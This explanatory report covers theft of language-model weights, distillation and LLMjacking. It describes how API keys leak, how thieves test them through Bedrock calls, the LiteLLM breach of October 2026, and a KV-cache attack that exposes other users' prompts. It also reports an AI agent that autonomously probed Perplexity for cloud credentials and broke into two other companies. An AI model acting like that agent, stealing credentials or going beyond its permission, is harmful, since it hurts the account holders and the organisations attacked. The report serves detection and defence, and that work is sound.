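# Model theft and unauthorised use of language-model endpoints: threat models for self-hosted and API-served models

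## What a model service consists of and what can be taken from it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, a small piece at a time. Training produces the model's weights, which are numbers, usually billions of them, stored in a set of files. Anyone with those files and powerful enough hardware can run the model. Most users never have the files and instead send text over a network to a machine that does, then read the text it returns.

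In the narrow sense, "model theft" means taking a model's weights. More broadly, it also covers copying a model's behaviour by collecting its answers, and running up usage on someone else's account or machine.

An organisation can face these problems as a provider, a paying customer or a self-hoster. A provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, runs models and sells access to them. A paying customer buys that access and builds something with it. A self-hoster runs a model, often an open-weight one (whose weights anyone may download), on machines it owns or rents. Many companies are more than one of these. A bank, for instance, might buy access to a large model for its call centre and run a small one in its own data centre for confidential files.

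### The path of one prompt

Suppose an insurer gives its staff a web page for asking about claims. When an employee types a ten-word question, the application (the program behind the page) combines it with standing instructions, the earlier conversation and perhaps a few pages of the claim file to form the prompt. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides a typical exchange into eight stages. The application uses the model twice, first to plan which outside tools to use, such as a database search, and then to write the final answer after the application has run those tools. The middle stages can repeat, so one short question can lead to several model calls, each containing far more text than the employee typed.

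In many firms, the prompt next passes through a gateway, commonly LiteLLM, which forwards requests to several model providers and stores the keys for them. Microsoft (2026), describing an attack on a LiteLLM server, reported that a gateway may hold each provider's keys, its own master key, records of the substitute keys it issues to teams inside the firm, and the address of its database, including the password.

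The prompt then reaches an inference endpoint, a network address that accepts prompts and returns a model's output. A login check controls access to the endpoint, usually by looking for an API key, a secret string sent with the request that identifies a paying account. On a cloud platform, a cloud credential can serve the same purpose, and it may also give access to storage, databases and machines unrelated to the model. Anyone who has an ordinary API key can use it to get answers from the model, and the account it belongs to is charged.

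Requests that pass the check go to the serving software. In vLLM, an open-source serving program, API servers receive the requests, an engine core schedules them, and one worker process for each graphics processor (GPU) loads the weights and does the arithmetic. The weights therefore exist in at least two places, on disk and in GPU memory. GPU memory also holds the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for text the model has already read so that the server doesn't have to recompute them for each new piece of output. Because one server handles many users at once, the same memory holds traces of different people's prompts.

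The answer goes back the way the prompt came. On the way, one or more of the machines may write a log, which can contain anything from a time stamp to the full text of prompt and answer, and a billing meter adds to the account's total. The meter counts tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, each a short word or part of one. Providers usually set one price for tokens going in and a higher one for tokens coming out:

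cost = (input tokens × input price) + (output tokens × output price)

At illustrative prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, a 4,000-token prompt with a 500-token answer costs 3.25 cents. Sending that request once a second for a day costs about $2,800. A self-hoster pays to buy the machine or rent it by the hour, rather than per token, so the cost is nearly the same whether the machine is busy or idle.

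### Who controls each part, and who pays

A customer can buy a model directly from its provider or through a cloud platform. One such platform, Amazon Bedrock from Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells models from many makers through one cloud account.

| Part | Bought from the provider | Bought through Bedrock | Self-hosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application and gateway | Customer runs and pays | Customer runs and pays | Self-hoster runs and pays |
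| Login check | Provider runs it; customer guards the key | AWS runs it; customer guards credentials and sets permissions | Self-hoster sets it up, or fails to |
| Serving software and GPUs | Provider runs them; customer pays by use | AWS runs them; customer pays AWS | Self-hoster runs them and pays for the machine |
| Weights | Provider holds them | AWS holds a copy | Self-hoster holds them |
| Logs | Provider and customer each keep their own | AWS and customer; for some models the maker too | Self-hoster keeps them |
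| Billing meter | Provider runs it | AWS runs it | None, apart from rent and electricity |

According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS keeps a separate deployment account on Bedrock for each model maker in each region, copies the maker's software into it, and gives the maker no access. The maker therefore can't see the logs or customers' prompts. This arrangement also means that the secrecy of a closed model's weights depends on AWS's security as well as the maker's.

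The rule about prompts now has an exception for two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to AWS's *Data retention*, customers can normally use these models only if they agree to share data with Anthropic. Anthropic then receives their prompts and the models' answers, which may be retained for up to 30 days. AWS can waive this requirement for individual accounts in coordination with Anthropic. Where a customer's documents end up therefore depends on the model as well as the platform.

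AWS takes responsibility for the infrastructure and makes customers responsible for their content, settings and account credentials, including any leaked keys. For applications that call a model, AWS also makes customers responsible for the stored conversations and the prompt store.

A self-hoster has to arrange separately everything that a provider includes in its price, and serving software does only part of that work. vLLM's *Security* warns that the program's own key check covers only some of the server's addresses, and that anyone who can reach certain others can run the same model without a key. The developers advise operators to put a reverse proxy, a server that passes on only approved kinds of request, in front of vLLM and to handle authentication, rate limiting and logging there.

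### What a thief can take

An attacker can steal paid usage by running requests on someone else's account. Tom's Hardware reported on a developer whose Google account was charged $82,314.44 within 48 hours, apparently through a stolen key for Gemini, Google's model family. The account normally ran to about $180 a month, so the charges equalled about 38 years of ordinary spending. These figures come from the developer's Reddit post, which also said that Google's representative cited the company's shared responsibility model and indicated that the charges would probably stand.

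Stolen computing capacity is more flexible, because whoever controls a GPU can choose what it runs. SiliconANGLE, reporting on research that Google published in September 2026, describes an attacker who found an exposed GitHub access token and used it to start high-performance GPU machines at the victim's expense.

A developer can copy a model's behaviour through its normal interface by sending it a large number of prompts, saving the answers and training another model on them. Engineers call this distillation, and it is an ordinary technique when the developer owns both models or has permission. Anthropic alleges that seven China-based laboratories distilled Claude without permission, using proxy networks and fake accounts (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks*, 2026).

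Models themselves have also been stolen outside the AI industry. According to SiliconANGLE, the same Google research describes extortionists who took a privately developed model and drug research from a healthcare organisation and demanded money not to make them public.

Prompts and documents are at risk in any system that they pass through or are stored in. In 2023 a bug in ChatGPT's serving system exposed some users' data to others. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) lists names, email addresses and payment details among the leaked data. *Here is a GIFT* (2026) describes a way to cause a similar mix-up deliberately. The researchers took control of a vLLM server through a known flaw in an older version. They then altered the routine that looks up which blocks of the KV cache belong to which request, so that it always returned the first request's blocks. The GPU still ran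 its usual programs, but it processed other users' requests with the first user's cached text. The researchers confirmed the attack with two simulated users who sent their prompts at the same time.

The server also holds other secrets, which may be worth more than the model. In the LiteLLM attack that Microsoft investigated, the intruders read provider keys and a database address from the running gateway, then used the address to log in to the database and copy its tables of models and keys. One break-in at a gateway can therefore let intruders use every provider it connects to without authorisation.

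### Threat models, and who the attackers are

A threat model sets out what there is to lose (the assets), who might want it (the attackers), how they could get it (the routes), and what would follow if they did (the consequences). One entry in the insurer's threat model might be that a reseller of stolen access takes paid usage with an API key that a programmer left in public code, running up a five-figure bill before anyone looks. Writing out such entries is useful because each suggests its own remedy. In this example, a spending cap, which stops service when usage reaches a limit, would reduce the bill but would not protect the insurer's claim files.

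The parts of a model service, and what can be taken from it, depend on how the system is built. Moia and colleagues, whose review draws on 198 works about attacks and defences, describe each system by its life-cycle stage, its use and seven design choices. Two of these choices matter a great deal here: where the model runs (on the organisation's premises, in a cloud, on the user's device or a mix of these) and whether several users share it.

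Casual free riders want to use a good model without paying for it. Resellers want to profit by selling access through stolen keys, which cost them almost nothing. In 2024, Sysdig, the cloud-security company that coined the term LLMjacking for the unauthorised use of someone else's model access, found some thieves using the models themselves and others selling access to people banned by a provider or to buyers in sanctioned countries. Price is only part of the appeal for these customers, because they could not have opened an account legitimately.

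Rival developers want to copy a model's behaviour, so they want the best model they can reach. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers eight months of cases, from fraud to cyberattacks. The culprits used a model of the company's top Fable or Mythos class in only one case, which involved distillation. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that the money American companies have spent on guarding their weights does not prevent distillation, because the copier never needs the weights.

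Insiders are employees or contractors, and they are dangerous because they already have some of the access that others must steal. Their motives include money, a grievance or a job offer from a competitor. Zhang and colleagues group insider access with badly configured storage as one route to a deployed model. The other routes they list are side channels, which are indirect signals such as response times, and extraction through the API.

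State-backed groups want research secrets and sometimes computing resources they can use unobserved. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) attributed the extraction attempts it had seen to private companies and researchers, and reported no direct attacks on frontier models by state-backed groups. In September, Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reported Google's finding that state-sponsored spies and extortion gangs were increasingly targeting proprietary AI research and models. One Chinese state group, which Google tracks as UNC6508, targeted academic, medical and military research institutions in North America. Google also suspects UNC6508 of running open-weight models inside hijacked cloud accounts, where no commercial provider can monitor the prompts. These models are free to download,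 so the group would have used the accounts for their hardware and privacy.

### The same attack on different operators

A stolen API key quickly and visibly costs the paying customer money. To the provider, the extra usage at first looks like more business. The provider loses out later if it forgives the bill or if the user behind the key turns out to be someone it had banned. A self-hosted server has no token bill, so the owner instead notices slower answers, or pays for more rented machines if the system adds them automatically when demand rises.

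When the weights are stolen, the order of victims is nearly reversed. The provider of a closed model loses the product its revenue depends on, while the paying customer has no weights to lose. A self-hoster's loss depends on whether it changed the weights. If it runs an unmodified open-weight model, a thief gains nothing that isn't already free to download. If it trained the model further on its own records, the weights are a private asset, and their theft may also leak those records, since Moia and colleagues note that models can memorise and repeat confidential training data.

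Distillation follows the same pattern, since nobody needs to secretly copy the answers of an unmodified open-weight model when the model itself is available. But a server that runs a free model can still be worth attacking, because it has GPUs, a network connection, users' documents and any passwords its owner left there. An intruder who reaches an unprotected vLLM server can run prompts on it, pause it for everyone else or, in some configurations, replace the weights. In activity that Google suspects UNC6508 carried out, the intruders brought the models with them, so a victim need not have been running any model.

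## How credentials for paid models leak and how thieves test them

An API key or cloud credential doesn't prove who is sending it, so a thief who finds one exposed publicly doesn't need to break into anything. Checking whether it works takes seconds and costs almost nothing.

### Where keys leak

A program has to send its key with every request, and the quickest way to do that is to paste the key into the code. If the code then goes into a public repository (an online folder that also keeps a record of every change), the key goes with it. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) reports that GitGuardian, a company that scans for leaked secrets, found about 23.8 million keys, passwords and other secrets in code added to public GitHub repositories during 2024, 25% more than the year before. Many of those may have been dead or harmless. The Hacker News' *26,400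 Valid Cloud and AI Credentials Found Exposed in Public Gitee Repositories* (2026) counts only working credentials, including OpenAI and DeepSeek keys, found in a scan of 7.25 million repositories on Gitee, a Chinese counterpart of GitHub.

Removing a key from a repository in a later commit doesn't help much, because the earlier version stays in the history, which anyone who downloads the repository can search. Even if the owner rewrites the history, copies may survive elsewhere, and the provider will still accept the key.

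The code that a website sends to visitors' browsers is just as public. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) reports that 1,748 valid keys to 14 popular services had been exposed on the web for an average of 12 months.

Container images leak keys in a similar way. An image packages a program with everything it needs to run, and developers publish images on registries such as Docker Hub for others to download. Each step in building an image adds a layer. If one step copies in a file of keys and a later step deletes it, the finished program can't access the file, but the earlier layer still contains it. In 2023, *Secrets Revealed in Container Images* found secrets in 8.5% of 337,171 images. Most were private encryption keys, and 3,158 were API secrets.

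AI keys now make up a large share of such finds. Flare's *Thousands of Exposed Secrets Found on Docker Hub, Putting Organizations at Risk* reports more than 10,000 leaking images in one month of scanning. Keys for AI models were the most common kind, at almost 4,000. Binarly's *Containers Don't Keep Secrets* (2026) reports that 199 credentials from Docker Hub images still worked when tested. These included 54 keys for OpenAI, 23 for Hugging Face (a site that hosts models) and four for Anthropic, compared with only five for AWS.

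Operators who keep keys out of their code often put them in a configuration file on the server, commonly named .env. A badly configured web server will send that file to anyone who requests it by name. Thieves can also buy lists of places to look. SecurityWeek reported that a list of 67,000 web addresses exposing Git configuration files, which can contain logins, sold for $100. Cloud storage can leak credentials in the same way. In one intrusion that Sysdig investigated, the attacker found valid AWS credentials in publicly readable storage, compromised 19 identities in the victim's account, ran models on Bedrock and started GPU machines to train other models.

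A server can also leak credentials that nobody wrote down. Machines on AWS get temporary credentials from a metadata service at an internal address that outsiders can't reach directly. A user might give that address to a chatbot that summarises web pages. If the server fetches it without checking, the reply may contain the machine's credentials. This attack is called server-side request forgery (SSRF). A newer version of the metadata service, IMDSv2, requires the caller to request a temporary pass in a particular way first, which a server tricked into fetching a page usually can't do.

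People can also be tricked into giving access away. After a user logs in, the service gives the browser an access token to send with later requests. A thief who captures the token with a fake login page or malware can take over the session without knowing the password. *Passkey-themed social engineering leads to identity and cloud compromise* (Ramakrishnan, Vaghela and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who used passkeys, a newer replacement for passwords, as a pretext. Once inside an account, they used its multi-factor login settings to keep their access and went through its files and email. Such an intruder could find any key that staff had emailed to each other or pasted into a shared document.

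Malware can collect keys from a developer's computer. Jetstream Security (2026) investigated the infected computer of an employee who had stored OpenAI, Anthropic and Bedrock keys on the desktop. On 7 May, only three of 93 antivirus products flagged the malicious file. Developers' own tools can also steal keys. *Fifteen JetBrains Marketplace Plugins Steal API Keys* (Muncaster, 2026) reports an example involving code-editor plugins.

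A customer can avoid all these mistakes and still lose a key it gave to another company. OpenCode, which makes an AI coding tool, disclosed a breach that may have exposed the provider keys of 1.4% of its users, according to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026). It was one of at least nine AI developer platforms to disclose incidents in October 2026. Read and McCarthy (2026), in *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms*, link that series of attacks to large-scale LLMjacking.

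### What a thief checks first

Thieves need to sort leaked AWS keys because some won't work, and some working ones will belong to accounts that can't run any model. *Beyond valid credentials* (McCloskey, 2026) examines a script that does this sorting. McCloskey, who works at Datadog Security Labs, the research arm of a monitoring company, found the script on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for analysis. The script reads a list of credentials, tries them in several AWS regions and saves the ones that work.

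The script's first call to AWS is GetCallerIdentity, which returns the account number and the user or role that the key belongs to. This call works with any live key, whatever its permissions. The script then calls ListFoundationModels in each region to find out which models Bedrock offers there. If the thief has chosen to test whether the models will run, the script then calls ListInferenceProfiles, because some models are available only through inference profiles.

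AWS grants permission to list models separately from permission to run them, so the script still has to try running one. It sends the single word "ping" through Converse, a Bedrock call that has the same format for every chat model, limits the answer to four tokens, and counts any answer as success. At the illustrative prices used earlier, a test with ten tokens in and four out would cost 0.015 cents. The small models that the script picks by default cost even less, so the test would not trigger a spending alert.

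The script can also call GetCredits to check whether the account has promotional credits that a thief could use up. A special mode checks for access to Anthropic's models. AWS requires new customers to describe their intended use before they run Claude, and if the account hasn't done so, the script detects the error and stops trying Claude models in that region. According to a comment in the code, the script leaves out one common setting because newer Claude models reject it, which would make a working key look invalid. Someone is evidently keeping the tool up to date. McCloskey suspects from the wordy comments that a language model wrote the script.

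Other thieves vary the last step. Two credential-harvesting platforms that Datadog had studied earlier used InvokeModel, an older Bedrock call, on several Anthropic models. In 2024 Sysdig saw thieves test keys without generating an answer. They requested an answer of impossible length and could tell from the type of error whether the key had access.

Each of these calls leaves an entry in CloudTrail, AWS's log of activity in an account.

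| What the thief wants to know | Entry in CloudTrail | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the key live? | GetCallerIdentity | Ordinary software makes this call too, so look for an unfamiliar address or program |
| Which models can it reach? | ListFoundationModels, ListInferenceProfiles | Suspicious across several regions within seconds, or in an account that doesn't use models |
| Will a model answer? | Converse or InvokeModel | Refused calls matter as much as successful ones |
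| What is the account worth? | GetCredits | An application that only runs models has no reason to ask |

Any one of these entries may be innocent, but the sequence is much harder to explain innocently, especially when the key belongs to a program that normally makes only one kind of call. The security newsletter tl;dr sec summarises rules for detecting stolen Bedrock keys. The rules check for unusual network addresses, unusual hours and the use of general-purpose request tools instead of AWS's own software. CloudTrail doesn't record the text of the prompt, so the owner has to switch on Bedrock's separate log of model calls to see it.

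### How quickly thieves find a key

Researchers have measured credential theft by planting canary credentials, which are keys with no legitimate use that raise an alarm when someone tries them. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, hrbrmstr (2026) put AWS canaries in .env files on honeypots, decoy servers that record what attackers do. Over six days in late August and early September, the honeypots gave out 52 or 53 sets of credentials (the post has both figures), mainly to machines rented from Google Cloud.

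The thieves' script checked a list of places where developers keep AI keys, including the settings files of Claude's desktop app and of the coding tools Cursor and Aider. It sent requests under dozens or hundreds of false names, many of them the names of AI companies' web crawlers, so that filters trusting those crawlers would let it through.

On 29 August, a machine in Tokyo took 17 sets of credentials and, ten seconds after the honeypot issued them, made 19 Converse calls to Nova Micro, the cheapest generative model that Amazon sells. On 3 September, a machine in Brussels did the same but made only one call, also after ten seconds. AWS refused every call because the canary credentials were not allowed to do anything. The ten-second figure comes from these two timed thefts, probably by the same script. A separate operator used stolen canaries to ask about the account's email and text-message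 services rather than its models, making 34 calls in one second.

*Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (Markovic, 2026) describes a larger experiment by Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University. Over four months, they published 300 copies of a common web-server image on eight registries. Each copy contained decoy AWS, OpenAI and Anthropic keys, and the researchers didn't advertise the images.

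The first 100 images all went to Docker Hub. Bots tried the AWS keys after a median of 51 seconds, and the fastest attempt came after 7.86 seconds. They tried 93% of the keys within five minutes and all of them within 15. Over the whole experiment, the AWS keys received more than 140,000 calls from over 5,000 network addresses. About half of those addresses sent no more calls after one to look up the key's owner.

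The researchers also worked out that the bots were so fast because Docker Hub publicly lists recently published images, and each image's build history shows which layers probably hold credentials. A bot can download only those layers and search them for strings that look like keys. It doesn't have to run the image, and almost none did. Hidden alarms that would have detected this went off three times in all. Docker Hub's public download counter runs five or six minutes behind, so it can't warn the owner in time.

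Each new image brought a small burst of use of the OpenAI keys, and then nothing happened for several weeks. About a month after the last image went up, one key received 143 requests in under 24 hours. The requests used more than 18 million input tokens, or about 126,000 each, and emptied the account. The researchers speculate that thieves had tested the keys and sold them to buyers who used them later. The wait was shorter for the Claude keys, which thieves drained in a single day, after an update to the images on the eighth day.

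In the second round, some of the OpenAI and Anthropic keys had restricted permissions. According to Markovic, the thieves made no calls with those keys that would have used tokens. They apparently checked what each key could do and skipped the restricted ones.

Two other decoy studies had similar results. *Compromised in 90 seconds* (CyberDesserts, 2026) monitored AWS canaries on an imitation AI server for five days, and thieves tested most of them in under 90 seconds. In Entro's *LLMjacking in the Wild*, researchers deliberately leaked real AWS keys, and bots validated the keys, listed models and tried to run one.

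The ten-second figure measures the time from the theft to the first test, while the Stony Brook figures start at publication and so include the time a bot needed to find the image. All the decoys were also in places that bots already watch, and bots may take much longer to find a key in the code of an obscure website. But a key that still works after a year hasn't necessarily escaped notice, because a thief may have tested it on the first day and set it aside.

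### Agents that hunt for keys

The bots in these experiments followed fixed scripts, but in the autumn of 2026 someone used an AI agent for the same purpose. ThreatRoundup's *One Prompt, 276 Tasks* (2026) reports that the attacker targeted Perplexity, an AI search company, to try to steal cloud credentials that would give access to two top-tier models through Bedrock. Nearly everything known about the attack, including the claim that Perplexity's defences held, comes from the company's own account of 2 December.

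The attacker opened a few disposable accounts in late October and probed slowly at first. On 2 November the agent switched to fast sweeps. The largest sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes, trying some 28,000 possible addresses within Perplexity's service. That averages about 62 requests a second, so the reported rate of more than 200 a second must have been a brief peak. On 3 November the agent sent roughly 9,300 requests in one 15-minute period and 12,700 in another. The attacker spread the work across more than 40 email accounts and about 290 proxy addresses to avoid being blocked.

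Perplexity fetches web pages for its users, and the agent tried to make it fetch credentials from the AWS metadata service. According to *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (Markovic, 2026), some probes disguised the internal address, and others led Perplexity to an outside page that redirected to an internal one. The agent also used domain names that can point to a harmless address when the server checks them and to an internal one a moment later.

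Perplexity's servers check the destination of each outgoing request, and that check, together with ordinary permission checks, stopped every probe. The agent also guessed at the names of secret files in Perplexity's cloud storage. CloudTrail recorded 3,681 failed lookups over 14 hours, and the agent didn't open any private file. Perplexity's agent platform detected the probing in the logs and alerted the security team. The attack stopped within a week of the first big sweep.

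While the probing was still going on, Perplexity traced some of it to the attacker's server, where more than 10,000 files had been left publicly readable. The files showed that the agent ran on Cairn, an open-source framework for penetration testing, which normally means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The operator sets a goal, and Cairn records findings and assigns further tasks. In one campaign, a single agent created 276 tasks over 19.5 hours and ran up to 14 at once. Perplexity counted 37 lines of attack that the agent had marked as dead ends, 19 of which the agent later used as starting points for new attempts.

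The files also described attacks on two other companies, which Perplexity warned on 4 November but hasn't named. At the first, the agent searched the deleted history of a code repository and found a customer's OAuth credential, which lets one program act in another on a user's behalf. The credential still worked, and the agent used it to take administrator control of that customer's workspace. From there it reached internal systems and AWS credentials. At the second company, it broke into a demonstration environment, set up a way to keep its access, and took password stores, AWS keys and secrets from Kubernetes, a system that manages containers.

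Perplexity based this account on the agent's own records, and warned that they may exaggerate its success. Neither company has commented publicly, so the details of both break-ins remain unconfirmed. By Perplexity's account, the agent never got access to the Bedrock models, which was its main aim. It did get into the first company, and the only reported route was an old leaked credential. ThreatRoundup says the agent searched public code, packages and container images for keys before it tried any accounts.

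Other groups have taken up the method. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used a framework called ARTEX to search GitHub for the secrets that applications use to log in through OAuth. Their agents then logged in as those applications and took further actions inside the victims' organisations. Later in November, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) named six groups that had misused the framework, including Salt Typhoon and Onyx Sleet. They used it to speed up existing activities, such as mapping networks and attacking logins.

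Defenders can see this speed in their logs. Elastic's *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* describes an AI-run intrusion that involved eight identities in four AWS accounts over 16 days, during which CloudTrail once recorded 56 calls in 141 milliseconds. Legitimate automation also works in bursts, so defenders need to know what is normal for each key.

### Revoking and restricting keys

A leaked key works until its owner revokes it, which means telling the provider to stop accepting it. Flare found that developers often removed leaked secrets from their images, but that 75% failed to revoke or replace the underlying keys. In August 2026 the security company Truffle Security said it had found more than 9,300 leaked AWS keys that were still active (Muncaster, 2026, *Researchers Uncover Thousands of Leaked AWS Keys*). *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that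 those 768 keys gave full control of an account. AWS's containment policy blocks some actions by leaked keys but leaves many others open.

Telling owners that their keys are exposed helps to some extent. *Keys on Doormats* reports that about half of the exposed keys disappeared within two weeks after the people responsible were notified. Delay in revoking a key can be costly. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*, reports that thieves used a stolen key belonging to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, for three weeks. *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that an exposed key that nobody had revoked led to a much larger compromise.

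Revoking a leaked key also doesn't shut out a thief who has already gained control of other identities. The intruder in Sysdig's case controlled 19 identities, and cancelling the first key would have left the other 18. The owner therefore has to search the logs for everything the key did while it was exposed, and remove any users or keys the thief created.

Short-lived credentials limit the damage when nobody notices the leak. A program can ask AWS for a credential that expires after an hour, for example, and request another when needed. Such a short expiry would have stopped the thief who waited a month to use the OpenAI key. It wouldn't stop a thief who acts at once, and the canaries that thieves tried after ten seconds were temporary credentials. Replacing keys every night has the same weakness, because a thief who gets a key at nine in the morning has most of a day to use it.

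Narrow permissions have stronger evidence behind them, since the thieves in the Stony Brook experiment left every restricted key alone. An owner can limit a key to one model, or limit a cloud credential to Bedrock, with no access to storage or user accounts. But an application's key must be able to run some model, and a thief who steals the key can use whatever the application can. Restrictions will keep someone with a stolen chatbot key out of the customer database, but they may not prevent a large bill.

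Secret scanning looks for strings that resemble keys, ideally before the code or image goes public. A later scan may be too late, since the median time to the first test of a leaked key on Docker Hub was 51 seconds. Scanners also produce many false alarms. In *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images* (2026), one popular scanner flagged 76.9% of the images, with 4.9 million hits. Of 1,100 hits that the researchers classified, 1,097 weren't credentials, and about 60% of those were checksums and operating-system data. A scanner can reduce false alarms by checking with the provider whether each key works, as Binarly did, but this typically can't establish who owns the key or everything it can do.

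The operator of an AI agent that calls outside services can keep the keys in a vault, a separate program that adds the right key to each approved request. The model never reads the key, so nobody can trick the model into revealing it. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* examines this design and notes that a store of secrets is itself a target. In 2024 Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to the secrets its users had stored for their hosted applications, and advised them to replace their keys.

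Because thieves test stolen keys quickly, a canary key can alert an operator soon after it is stolen. The operator can place one wherever a thief is likely to look, such as beside the real keys in a configuration file, and attach a policy that denies everything. The thief's first check still succeeds, because AWS will identify any live key, but the attempt to run a model then fails and triggers an alert. In hrbrmstr's experiment, the refusal contained the name of the deny-all policy, so an attentive thief could have recognised the trap, but only after triggering the alert.

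A canary key doesn't protect the real key next to it. If a bot tests both within ten seconds, the thief will have access before anyone reads the alert. The alert therefore has to trigger a script that revokes the neighbouring keys automatically, and the operator has to know in advance which keys those are and what will stop working without them.

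## Gateways that store keys for many providers

A firm that uses several providers' models can end up with copies of its keys in dozens of places. If the insurer has 20 applications that each store keys for four providers, there are 80 copies that could leak, and replacing one provider's key means changing the settings of all 20 applications. A gateway stores the four keys in one place and lets the applications use them without holding copies.

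### How a gateway issues its own keys

An administrator enters each provider's key into the gateway once, then creates a substitute key for every team or application, usually with a budget and a list of permitted models. An application sends its substitute key with each prompt. The gateway looks up that key in its database, checks the budget and permitted models, and replaces the substitute with the provider's key before forwarding the request. When the answer comes back, the gateway adds the cost to the team's total.

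Teams usually run a gateway to set budgets, keep logs, and reach commercial and local models through a single interface (Cornelißen, 2026, *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*). LiteLLM lets a programmer call more than 100 model services in OpenAI's format, so a team can change models without rewriting its software. One API is another open-source gateway. Dify, a tool for building chatbots and similar applications, also keeps provider keys in its settings.

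An administrator's login gives access to all of this at once. In LiteLLM, that login can be a single string, the master key. If a thief steals a substitute key with a budget of $50 a day, the insurer loses at most $50 a day until somebody revokes it. With the master key, the thief can create a new key without a budget and use it on all four provider accounts. A thief who also copies the providers' keys from the server can send requests straight to the providers, bypassing the gateway's budgets and logs.

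### Default keys and flaws in LiteLLM

LiteLLM's documentation uses an example master key, and some operators never change it. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that Wiz, a cloud-security company owned by Google, scanned about 3,000 publicly accessible LiteLLM gateways and found that nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no login. The count was 294 of 3,074, according to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026).

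The Wiz researchers used Claude Code, an AI coding tool, to search LiteLLM's code for weaknesses that would let an intruder do more than run up a bill. They found that an administrator could write custom code for filtering prompts, which the gateway would run with full control of the machine. Anyone who logged in with the example key could therefore take over the server, which in Wiz's tests also gave access to the server's cloud permissions.

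Another flaw let intruders in without a valid key. LiteLLM can connect models to outside tools through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Its MCP address accepted any access token as proof of login. Wiz confirmed the flaw in hundreds of gateways on the internet. According to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure*, it affects versions before 1.84.0.

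In October, the security company Check Point reported two LiteLLM flaws that could let someone with a low-level account run code, take over an administrator's account and steal provider keys (Ahmed, 2026, *Check Point Reports LiteLLM Flaws Enabling Admin Takeover and API Key Theft*). On a gateway with these flaws, a substitute key's budget does not limit what its holder can do.

After intruders read the keys from a running gateway, they still have to get the keys out. In the attack that Microsoft investigated, the intruders' program tried three download tools in turn, so if the network blocked one, another might still get through.

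### The LiteLLM compromise of October 2026

In a software supply-chain attack, someone adds malicious code to a program that the victims then install. LiteLLM's users suffered one on 21 October 2026. Two days later the company published its account of the causes, Wang (2026), *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*.

The incident began on 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM put a configuration file in a public code repository. The file contained the master key to the company's own installation of LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool that let AI agents propose changes to code and was separate from the gateway. The team noticed quickly, overwrote the file's entry in the repository and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.

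The platform accessed LiteLLM's code on GitHub with a token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organisation, rather than through a special account with few permissions. On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, an attacker used the master key to enter the platform and took that token, gaining control of every LiteLLM repository. This kind of token represents a login that has already passed two-factor authentication, and GitHub doesn't ask its holder for further confirmation before sensitive changes.

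Over the following days, the attacker extracted secrets from LiteLLM's automated build system by adding code to internal repositories. These secrets included the access tokens of two engineers who could approve changes, and logins to several other internal systems. Wang reports that the attacker searched those systems mainly for keys to providers' models.

LiteLLM assembles its releases in a separate repository with strict approval rules. The attacker proposed a change there that would make the release process fetch the package from a malicious repository, but couldn't get it approved. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the approval rules and made the change.

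Normally, an account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office must also approve each release. Earlier that week, the team had relaxed this rule to get bug fixes out faster, so that one engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. Wang notes that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway, though this would have left more conspicuous traces in the logs.

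LiteLLM version 1.107.0 appeared at about 11:40 UTC on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, and on registries of container images. The LiteLLM team found out shortly before 13:00. The package stayed on PyPI until 13:23. The images stayed up until 14:20 because the team had to wake the people with access to the image registry. LiteLLM's official release system had built and signed the package, so a user who checked the signature would have found nothing wrong.

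Cornelißen, drawing on an analysis by the security firm SafeDep, describes malware that ran whenever any Python program started, whether or not the program used LiteLLM. It collected cloud credentials, passwords saved in browsers and access tokens for AI coding tools. On a gateway it also copied the provider keys from the database, and on a cloud machine it requested temporary credentials from the metadata service. It sent everything to a web address resembling LiteLLM's.

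Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the package, according to Martin (2026), *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. Within about four and a half hours of the package's release, the attacker was testing stolen AWS credentials to see which of Amazon's AI models they could reach, much as other thieves do with leaked keys. Wiz recognised the pattern as LLMjacking. By 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

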